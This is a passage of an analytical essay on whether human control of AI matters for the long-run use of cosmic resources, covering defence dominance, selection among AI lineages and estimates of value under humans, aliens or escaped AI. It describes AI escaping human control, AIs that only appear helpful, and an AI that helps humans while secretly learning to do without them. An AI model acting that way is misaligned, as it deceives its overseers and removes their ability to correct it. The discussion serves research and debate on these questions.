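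*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a strong advantage, because small arsenals are enough to deter an attack. When offence has a strong advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be quick and less costly. The states do worst in between, where they need heavy arms to keep the peace. If the balance between galaxies is in this middle range, civilisations might keep their territory but use much of its resources for weapons.

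Vacuum decay is a different kind of danger. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it is not, a violent enough event could start a bubble of lower-energy space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The reader who gave the 80 per cent estimate puts the chance that anyone could trigger this at about 40 per cent, but does not count it against defence dominance because the attacker would gain no resources. Yet even a small group could do it, and since no fortification would help, the only protection would be to stop everyone within reach from trying.

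If someone would trigger decay in half the universes where it was possible, the expected loss would be 20 per cent, as large as the estimated loss to power-maximisers. Decay started by aliens would destroy Earth's region whoever governed it, so this risk reduces how much is at stake in human control without changing what humans should do. But humans could help prevent decay from starting in their own region, which gives them a reason to keep enough control over Earth's AIs to police them.

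### Control behind a secure border

Without defence dominance, humans could eventually lose everything because of even a small handicap. Suppose human oversight makes Earth's economy grow 1 per cent less per century than a rival's. If the two economies began level, Earth's would be only 37 per cent as large as the rival's after 10,000 years. If greater wealth made conquest possible, the rival could take the rest. With defence dominance, the rival would still be richer but couldn't use its wealth to take Earth's territory. Human control would make Earth somewhat poorer, and its people could decide whether that was worth it.

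The main disadvantage of human control would then come during the settlement phase. If humans expanded at 90 per cent of their neighbours' speed, they would end up with about 85 per cent of the territory they could have settled at full speed. That is a real loss, but it happens only once. Afterwards, humans could spend centuries debating how to use a galaxy without losing it. Where attack has the advantage, they would lose more through their slowness each time they met a stronger neighbour.

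A civilisation could therefore compete hard at first and pursue its own values once it was safe. Assadi compares this security to that of the Andaman Islanders, who remained hunter-gatherers long after farmers had taken most good land on the continents, because nobody could reach their islands by ship. The plan requires people to give up consumption now for the sake of a distant future. It also requires their values to survive the competition. If the probes' builders spent a thousand years rewarding whatever made expansion faster, they might no longer want anything but faster expansion by the time they were safe.

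Human control could cause the opposite failure. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that AI under the control of companies, police forces, militaries or governments may well never colonise space, because the task might fall outside those institutions' mandates or their leaders might not support it. Defence dominance would make this mistake permanent, because latecomers could not take what others had already settled. This risk is a good reason to ensure that somebody eventually has permission to launch, but a short delay would still do very little harm.

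### Whether anyone chooses the future

Assadi has a more general theory of when competition determines the future. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so their larger populations tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, though humanity never decided that farming was better.

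People today may underestimate this kind of pressure. They live well above subsistence, so they can keep customs that bring no competitive advantage, and technology changes too quickly for selection to settle on the most competitive institutions. Assadi points out that both conditions could end. Population could catch up with wealth if growth in wealth reached physical limits, and the same practices could keep outcompeting others for millions of years if technology stopped changing.

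Assadi thinks three things could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. Separate powers could agree to avoid these practices, as countries agreed to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Or a strong defensive advantage could let each group ignore its competitors. If nothing else would work, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that none of the three comes about. For example, if the chance of no world government is 50 per cent, the chance of no strong agreement without one is 60 per cent, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage without either is 20 per cent, the minimum is 6 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and Assadi does not argue for any particular estimate.

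Assadi leaves out meetings between civilisations, though he notes that the same problem would arise at each one. Those meetings remove most of the protection, because no government could rule neighbours who must wait two billion years for a reply, and the same delay would make agreement very hard. If government and agreement were both certain to fail, the minimum would rise from 6 per cent to 20 per cent, and defence would be the only protection left.

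If the strategy-stealing assumption were true, competitors with good values could match everyone else by copying their strategies. Competition might then use up a great deal of resources without driving out good values.

### When helping humans pays

Competition could even favour AI that helps humans, at least for a time. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models competing lineages of AI. The copies in a lineage share such things as training and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable them all at once. In each round of training and deployment, a copy either uses all its resources to replicate or diverts a fraction *c* of them to helping humans. Lo and Zhao call the helpful behaviour aligned, whatever the AI's motives.

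In ordinary rounds, helpful copies replicate less than other copies. But each round has a probability *p* of a shock that hits the whole lineage, after which humans do much of the repair work. If humans prefer to restore copies that have helped them, a lineage with no helpful copies may disappear at the first shock. Because growth compounds, disappearing once wipes out all earlier gains, however many there were. Selection can therefore favour lineages in which some copies help humans, as insurance against shocks.

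If humans offer only repairs, and no rewards in ordinary rounds, the proportion of helpful copies that selection favours is:

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*a*/(2*s* − 1)

Here *s* is the chance that humans restore a helpful copy, and 1 − *s* is the chance that they restore an unhelpful one. *a* is the lineage's ability to repair itself, as a fraction of humans' ability to repair it. The formula applies when *s* is above one half, and a negative result means that selection favours giving no help.

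The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts what unhelpful copies get when humans repair them by mistake, and the third subtracts what the AI can do for itself. The table uses a 2 per cent chance of a shock and a 10 per cent loss from helping.

| AI's ability to repair itself, relative to humans' | Humans always choose correctly | 95% correct | 85% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
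| 0 | 20% helpful | 15% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 15% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

With these figures, help disappears once the AI can repair itself about a fifth as well as humans can repair it, however carefully humans choose. Help also disappears if humans choose correctly less than about 85.5 per cent of the time, even when the AI cannot repair itself at all. Rewards in ordinary rounds could sustain help much better. If they fully made up for what a copy loses by helping, selection would favour lineages in which every copy helped.

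As AI becomes more autonomous, helping humans can lose its advantage in several ways. Once AI gets more protection from putting resources into its own repairs than from helping humans, selection switches abruptly to favouring self-repair. If the AI population grows while the amount of human repair work stays fixed, each AI may also receive too little of that work for it to matter. And humans may stop choosing carefully, because checking which copies helped takes effort and everyone shares the benefit.

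Lo and Zhao also find conditions under which selection keeps some copies helpful, but the rest do so much harm that the human population still falls to zero. This would not happen if AI depended completely on humans for repairs, because fewer humans would mean fewer repairs, and the AI population would collapse before it could eliminate them.

Direct control over which AIs may replicate has its own limits. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, humans reduce the replication of any AI they judge unhelpful, and misjudge one in ten. AIs that genuinely help replicate most when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. With a weaker penalty, AIs that ignore humans replicate most, and with a stronger one, AIs that only appear helpful do. The effects may also fade quickly once control ends. Suppose helping reduces an AI's replication by 5 per cent per generation, there are 50 AI generations in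 each human one, and humans no longer favour helpful copies. A fully helpful lineage would then shrink to about 8 per cent of its former size, relative to an unhelpful one, within one human generation.

Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody can yet measure most of the quantities involved. They assume that copies of the same AI act independently, that helpful activity raises human population growth while unhelpful activity lowers it, and that AIs don't plan ahead. A more capable AI could help humans for as long as it needed them for repairs while secretly learning to do without them, which would make the advantage even less secure than the model implies.

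### From AI lineages to civilisations

Nobody on Earth could repair a machine in another galaxy in time to matter, so AI there would have to repair itself. Under Lo and Zhao's model, it would gain nothing from helping humans. Human control over a large territory would therefore have to depend on the values people gave the AI before it left and on its willingness to accept later corrections, rather than on its need for humans.

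The same model gives some hope that those values would last. Selection can increase only the kinds of AI that already exist. If there are no completely unhelpful lineages, the least helpful of the existing ones takes over, unless errors or deliberate changes create a less helpful one. If every probe carried the same values and checked each copy against the original, selection would have almost no variation to act on. The error correction that Assadi describes would then do more to preserve human purposes than any system of rewards. But it would have to be nearly perfect, because a single changed copy could found a faster-growing lineage in an unsettled region.

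Selection between civilisations is much weaker than selection between AI lineages. Lineages compete for the same computers and customers in rounds that last from about three months to a year. Civilisations meet only at their borders, perhaps hundreds of millions of years after they begin to expand, and the winners do not produce new civilisations that compete again. If defence is dominant, there is no second round, and good and bad civilisations alike keep most of the space they reached, though those that started early or travelled fast hold somewhat more.

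However, selection may already have shaped civilisations before they meet. Each would have begun on one planet, where AI could copy itself quickly and rivals were too close together for distance to protect them. Competition is most likely to replace founders with AI, or to produce power-maximising values, under those conditions. The best reason to expect many AI-run civilisations is therefore competition before they expand. This also means that the main competitive threat to human control of Earth comes from other people and from AI on Earth, and much less from aliens.

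This conclusion would change if attackers had the advantage. A civilisation that conquered one neighbour could use that neighbour's resources to conquer the next, so small advantages would accumulate over many rounds of competition. Humans could then keep control of their own civilisation and still lose their territory after contact with another.

### Evidence that could decide it

Physicists could make progress on some of these questions without finding any aliens. They could work out whether anyone could trigger vacuum decay, how much energy scattered habitats would waste, and how far away a defender could detect a cold, dark projectile. A better estimate of the highest practical speed for probes would also help, because if ordinary probes can get very close to the speed of light, power-maximisers have little to gain by burning galaxies.

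Experiments on AI could test the claims about selection much sooner. Researchers could let AI systems train their successors for many generations, reward them for acquiring resources, and measure whether their original values survive. They could repeat the test with error correction and with humans allowed to change the values. If the values lasted only when nobody could change them, humans might be able to preserve their purposes across the universe but not their control.

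Astronomers might eventually be able to tell how other civilisations judged the danger of war. Millidge expects a galaxy prepared for war to give off waste heat evenly, with no bright, fixed centres of industry. A galaxy full of solar collectors fixed around its stars would belong to a civilisation that felt safe or had not yet met another.

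## How much better resources are used under human control

Territory matters only because of what a civilisation does with it. In the small model of the stakes, a unit of resources was worth 1 under human control, 0.5 in other civilisations, and 0.1 under an AI that escaped from Earth. Those were round numbers chosen to make the sums easy. Nobody can measure the real figures. People estimate them by asking where a civilisation's values come from, and their answers differ by orders of magnitude.

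### Soares's ranking

Soares gives the most explicit estimates, in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, written with Bensinger. He thinks the region Earth could reach would be most valuable if humans controlled it with a superintelligent AI that does what they would ideally want. He ranks humans who never build superintelligence second, a random alien species with AI aligned to its own goals third, and a misaligned superintelligence from Earth last. His vague intuition is that value falls by a large factor at each step.

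Soares sorts possible outcomes into categories. A "strong utopia" achieves at least 95 per cent of the region's potential value. A "weak utopia" achieves less, but is at least as good as filling the region with glorious human civilisations. A "pretty good" outcome is at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. "Meh" outcomes are worse than that but no worse than an empty region, and Soares separates those with much conscious experience from those with little or none. A "weak dystopia" is worse than an empty region. The table converts his odds into percentages.

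| Who shapes the region | Strong utopia | Weak utopia | Pretty good | Conscious meh | Unconscious meh | Weak dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with aligned superintelligence | ~100 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |
| Humans without superintelligence, if they keep the region | 14 | 68 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Humans without superintelligence, allowing for conquest | 3 | 15 | 21 | 15 | 42 | 3 |
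| A random alien species with aligned AI | 1 | 1 | 43 | 22 | 27 | 5 |
| Misaligned AI from Earth | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | 10 | 90 | ~0 |

Here ~0 means less than 0.5 per cent. In every row, Soares also puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as physics allows below 0.5 per cent. The third row is much worse than the second because he thinks humans without superintelligence would probably lose the region to aliens or to an alien AI.

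Soares puts misaligned AI below aliens mainly because evolution shaped both humans and aliens. Any evolved species descends from creatures that survived and reproduced, so it may care about some things we would recognise. AI training selects for success at whatever tasks the developers choose, which gives less reason to expect any overlap with human values. He also doubts that such AIs would be conscious. He is about 90 per cent confident that if we made hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1 per cent would be conscious.

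Such an AI could still be very capable. Soares imagines a time machine that takes random actions and keeps resetting the universe until it ends up full of paperclips. The machine would produce this outcome as reliably as any planner, without thinking or feeling anything. An AI's success at controlling the world is therefore poor evidence that it can feel or enjoy anything.

Soares is less sure that aliens would do worse than humans. Human concern for strangers, animals and even imaginary creatures may come from an unusual history, in which our ancestors depended on people outside their families, could not calculate the benefit of each favour, and changed too fast for natural selection to narrow their sympathies again. Many aliens may lack that history. He imagines ant-like aliens who trade with us but would kill us if we were not well defended. Some overlap with human values could also make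 aliens worse, since a species that understands suffering might want to cause it, but he guesses that such species are rare.

The value of aliens might also depend partly on their interactions with us. Soares thinks meeting them would probably be better than being alone, even though humans would hold less territory, because much of the good could come from those interactions. He would still not give them stars just to make the shares equal.

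Humans without superintelligence rank second because they would have to use brains that hold fewer than ten items in working memory to work out what a good future is. Soares thinks they could eventually do well if people were always free to leave a failing society and start another.

We can infer less about average value from the table than it seems. On a scale where the full potential is 1, a 1.1 per cent chance of a strong utopia contributes about 0.01 to the aliens' average. If "pretty good" outcomes achieve a thousandth of the potential, their 43 per cent chance contributes only about 0.0004. Most of the aliens' expected value then comes from their small chance of a strong utopia. Soares rounds the corresponding chance for misaligned AI to zero, so it could be 0.4 per cent or one in a billion. Aliens might therefore be about three times as good as misaligned AI on average, or millions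 of times as good.

### Whether human preferences deserve priority

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, argues that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to favor human preferences over AI preferences. Total utilitarians want as much happiness or preference satisfaction as possible, whoever has it. Making an AI want what humans want does not by itself produce more of either. An AI could enjoy making paperclips, and Barnett does not think a person's wish for a luxury watch is much worthier than an AI's wish for a paperclip.

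Alignment would matter to such a utilitarian if it made future minds more likely to be conscious or to create happy minds. Barnett finds only weak reasons to expect either. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in both lineages, it may arise in most complex minds. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by kinds of information processing that AI could do.

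Few humans are total utilitarians, so few would use their resources mainly to create happy minds. Barnett expects people with advanced AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the machines that served them were conscious would then depend on which kind was cheaper to run, as it would under an escaped AI. Humans might even create fewer happy minds than the AI would, because many want to preserve wild habitats that a utilitarian might replace with something that could support far more happy minds. Barnett still thinks alignment is clearly valuable to anyone who cares especially about the human species or about people alive today.

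In an earlier essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable, Christiano questioned a common feeling that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He thought people feel this way because they compare AI to the children we raise, though comparing it to the companies we create is just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo, for example, might spread across the universe pursuing some strange equivalent of profit. Barnett answers that even this AI could be conscious, and that developers will probably train AI largely on human writing, so it should absorb many human ideas about what is worth having.

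But an AI can understand those ideas without caring about them, as Barnett accepts. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares rejects the charge that people who worry about misaligned AI are merely biased towards humans. He would be thrilled to see AIs that cared about sentient beings everywhere and helped them fulfil their own strange desires, but he doesn't think we are on track to build them. He and Barnett therefore agree about much of what would be good and differ mostly about which AIs humans will make.

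Barnett's conclusion that alignment may be roughly neutral for a utilitarian also requires a substantial chance that an escaped AI would produce more value than humans would. Uncertainty alone is not enough, because if the AI might produce anything from nothing to as much as humans would, it would produce less than them on average.

Suppose humans would produce *h*, and the AI is equally likely to produce nothing or 2*h*. The AI's average is then also *h*. But humans who kept control could first find out what the AI was like and hand over only if it was better, which nobody could do after an AI had escaped. They would then average 1.5*h*, because they would get *h* in the bad case and 2*h* in the good one.

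A reader of Barnett's essay raised this argument for keeping options open. Barnett replied that it arbitrarily favours human values, because humans would decide. To a utilitarian, the option's value is indeed proportional to the chance that humans would use it well. If they had a one in five chance of recognising a better successor and handing over to it, the option's value would be 0.1*h* rather than 0.5*h*. That is a much weaker reason for human control, though people could strengthen it by getting better at judging other minds.

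### Similar averages and different influence

Riché's second hypothesis is that other civilisations create about 90 per cent as much value per unit of resources as ours. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* calls this the similarity hypothesis. Riché has also speculated that the figure is 95 to 99 per cent.

Riché presumes that Earth is typical, and also argues that selection may make civilisations more alike. On Earth, between ten and ten thousand people might have most of the influence over what an expanding civilisation becomes. These people would have won a long series of contests between kinds of chemistry, planets, species, regions, states, companies and individuals. At each stage, the winners that start expanding soonest get the most territory. Riché expects these winners to resemble one another in being social, intelligent, good at cooperating and keen on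 technology. Evolution may also have given different species similar pleasures and pains. Riché acknowledges presenting only the case for similarity.

Even so, two civilisations can be alike in every general respect and still disagree about what is good. Suppose every civilisation achieves half of what it wants and cares about the others' aims a tenth as much as its own. Each would then rate itself at 0.5 and the others at 0.05. Humans would have good reason to prefer human control, even though nothing about Earth would be unusual.

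How much this matters depends on the standard we use. Soares thinks we have to judge the future by our own values, even if those values are generous enough to include aliens. Finnveden's guesses about overlapping values came to about 18 per cent, far below Riché's 95 per cent. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is equally good wherever it occurs, has more reason to accept Riché's figure, but only if other civilisations are about as likely as ours to promote pleasure.

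Riché's figure also compares aliens with Earth's average outcome, including failures, whereas Soares compares them with humans who have succeeded at alignment. Suppose two thirds of alien species succeed and those that do average 0.01, giving an overall alien average of about 0.007. If Earth has a 50 per cent chance of reaching its full potential, valued at 1, and otherwise achieves nothing, the alien average is about 1.3 per cent of Earth's. If Earth's chance is only 2 per cent, the alien average is about a third of Earth's. Pessimism about human alignment therefore makes Riché's hypothesis easier to believe.

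John objects that he can steer only humanity's future. His objection is stronger given his view, which *Power Laws of Value* argues for, that the best futures are enormously better than middling ones. But the objection is not evidence that Earth's average is higher.

Suppose each civilisation is equally likely to produce 0.01, 0.1 or 1 unit of value per unit of resources, for an average of 0.37. If we could raise Earth's result from 0.1 to 1, we would gain 0.9, more than twice what an average neighbour produces. Steering our future is worth more when the range of possible outcomes is wider, even if every civilisation has the same average. Steering would not make our average higher than the aliens', because they presumably have people like John steering their futures too. To expect a higher average from Earth, we would need evidence that people here steer unusually well.

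### Worlds shaped by competition

Soares's estimates are for aliens that aligned their AI and then pursued their own goals. They do not apply to civilisations whose values have changed under competition. A civilisation could start out like the aliens Soares considers and gradually lose everything that made its goals worthwhile, as its most successful members came to care only about growth.

Carlsmith compares this process to a demanding employer who gives workers only as much holiday as they need to stay productive, and would give none if he found workers who didn't need it. Consciousness, joy and love could disappear for the same reason if minds without them were slightly more efficient.

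In *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith warns against picturing a world of power-maximisers as mindless grey slime, since they would need excellent spaceships and a deep understanding of the universe. In *Consciousness and Competition*, a Forethought interview, he says such a world would have "godlike minds", though they might not be conscious. He thinks its value would depend largely on what those minds were like.

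Consciousness perhaps has the best chance of surviving. If any intelligent agent that can model and examine itself is conscious, even a ruthless civilisation would contain a vast amount of experience. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure, which would survive only if it is closely tied to agents getting what they want. Some useful things are beautiful, such as gazelles, but he points out that others, such as missiles, are not very beautiful. Cooperation is often useful, but mainly with those who have something to offer, so it gives the weak little protection.

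Competition might at least produce variety, since rivals would keep finding new strategies, as species do in an ecosystem. Carlsmith suggests that people may feel about such a world roughly as they do about nature, which some admire and others find horrifying. He thinks it could turn out all right, but is too likely to be really bad for us to let competition run without limits. Even if consciousness survived, the result would be worse than an unconscious civilisation if most of the minds suffered.

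Millidge is more hopeful. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, he argued that competition created human values. Groups that cooperate tend to beat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Curiosity and play helped our ancestors explore, while anger and envy helped them punish cheats. Cultures then turned these drives into ideas such as justice and duty. Competing AIs might develop something similar.

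Millidge also doubts that fierce competition eliminates diversity. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which limits its success and allows different strategies to coexist.

He thinks cooperative values evolve only among agents that have roughly equal power, gains from trade, good communication, and memories of how others have behaved. The agents must also be unable to calculate every consequence, so that they rely on rules such as "do not steal". AIs might not meet these conditions. One could become too powerful for the rest to restrain, or they could merge instead of trading. They might read one another's minds so well that nobody needed to be trustworthy, or work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them. AIs in such a world could still cooperate a great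 deal without anything we would call kindness.

Readers of Millidge's talk raised two further objections. The first is that evolution could have met the same needs with very different instincts, just as it gave crabs and mice very different legs. The second is that a society of AIs could have trust, reputation and alliances without including humans or anyone else able to enjoy them. Companies already have reputations and make agreements, but a universe containing only companies would be lifeless.

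The second objection seems right. Millidge gives a good reason to expect complex societies under competition, but a weaker reason to expect that anyone in them would have a good life. His conditions are also more likely to hold within a civilisation than between civilisations. Civilisations a billion light years apart would exchange too few messages to become friends, so any kindness between them would have to come from values they already had.

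It is not much reassurance that competition has produced good things before. In the Forethought interview, Carlsmith imagines a process in which small fish create bigger fish, which then eat them. A middle-sized fish can be glad that the process created it and still have good reason to stop the process before it creates a bigger fish.

We also could not rely on very intelligent minds to discover moral truths and act on them. Carlsmith imagines a false belief about some area of mathematics that makes people more powerful. Strong enough selection would eventually produce brilliant minds that got only that area wrong. Selection could similarly weaken the motive to do good, even in minds that knew what was good. How far this went would depend on how early competition ended.

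### Whether humans would use control well

For *h* to be high, humans must do more than keep control. *No Easy Eutopia* treats the value of the future as a product of many factors, so doing badly on any one of them can lose most of the value. If there were ten factors, humans would get about 11 per cent of the possible value if they scored 80 per cent on each, and about a thousandth if they scored 50 per cent.

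*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical review, notes that if a future's value were the product of hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth only 10^−20 as much as a near-best one. Improving the future could then matter far more than surviving, even if improving it were extremely difficult. But this figure assumes that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to get one right would probably do better on the others too, so the calculation may make good futures look much rarer than they are.

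A tiny fraction of the best possible value can still be a great deal of good. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* cautions that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be hollow or barren. For example, our own world without any harm or pain might have only a tiny fraction of the value of a great future.

Humans could also reach a narrow target by aiming at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers design them. The question is whether people in control would try to make the future as good as possible.

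*Beyond Existential Risk* disputes the argument that very rich people, even those with weak moral motives, might eventually devote almost all their wealth to doing good. The argument is that a person can use only so much wealth for their own benefit, whereas there is always more good to do. But some selfish desires have no natural limit, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. If many people each want to be the richest, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all. Moral motives can also be misguided. For example, a believer might fill the universe with temples to their god. A dictator could also choose never to learn what is good, for fear that it would change their goals.

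Moorhouse and MacAskill think a great future is more likely to come from a minority who aim at it and trade with everyone else. This is also the best answer to Barnett's point that few humans are utilitarians. Suppose the best uses of resources are a thousand times as valuable as ordinary ones, and people who want the best uses control 1 per cent of resources. If everyone else produces 1 unit of value per unit of resources, the average is about 11, and the minority produces about 91 per cent of the total. An escaped AI that produced only ordinary value would produce about an eleventh as much as these humans would with the same resources, even though most of them never tried to do good.

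However, the minority would need to survive, and under a single dictator it might not. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that threats could cancel or reverse the gains from trade. Someone who knew what the minority most hated could demand resources for not creating it. Which humans have control may therefore matter as much as whether humans have it. The answer to Barnett would also fail if an escaped AI allowed a similar minority of AIs to exist, which is possible if it learned its values from human writing.

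### How the stake changes

In the crowded example, Earth's share is 5 units and other civilisations would recover 84 per cent of it. The table keeps *h* at 1 and varies how well an escaped AI would do. The last two columns show whether the AI's expansion would be better than none, first with good neighbours and then with neighbours as poor as Soares's estimates might imply.

| Value per unit under an escaped AI | Stake in control | Escaped AI compared with no expansion, *a* = 0.5 | Escaped AI compared with no expansion, *a* = 0.01 |
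|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −2.1 | −0.04 |
| Half of *h* | 2.5 | +0.4 | +2.5 |
| Equal to *h* | 0 | +2.9 | +5.0 |

The stake in control falls steadily as the AI improves, and disappears if the AI does as well as humans. Someone who gave the three rows probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent would expect the AI to produce a quarter of *h*, so the stake would be 3.75.

If humans would achieve only a tenth of what is possible, *h* is 0.1 and the stake in control is at most 0.5, unless the AI does active harm. Raising *h* to 0.2 would then be worth as much as preventing a takeover by an AI that would create nothing of value, and raising it to 1 would be worth nine times as much. But raising *h* helps only if humans keep control. If they have an even chance of doing so, raising *h* from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth 0.25 in expectation, while raising the chance of control by ten percentage points without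 improving *h* is worth 0.05.

### What would narrow the disagreement

A good theory of consciousness would help most. Soares expects almost no misaligned AI to be conscious, while Barnett suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sophisticated minds, which explains much of their disagreement. Carlsmith argues that the material a mind is made of probably doesn't matter to whether it is conscious. If your brain were a computer made of gold, and someone gradually replaced the gold with silver without changing the algorithm, you would still say you were conscious, for the same reasons as before. This suggests that digital minds could be conscious, but it doesn't show which ones would be. Carlsmith also warns that real neurons may be impossible to replace in this way.

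Researchers could learn more about what AIs want by giving them spare resources and seeing whether they help minds that can do nothing for them in return. The AIs would have to believe that nobody was testing them. Experiments with many competing AIs could test Millidge's conditions one at a time, by making agents easier to copy, merge or monitor and checking whether they still treated weaker ones well. Evidence about humans is easier to get, because very rich people already have more than they can use. What they do with the surplus gives some indication of how humans might use a galaxy, though they are not a random sample.

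Two people could agree on exactly what an escaped AI would build and how its minds would feel, and still disagree about how valuable the result would be, because one counts only happiness and the other also cares about friendship, beauty or the continuation of human history. The first might set *m* equal to *h*, while the second might put *m* close to zero.
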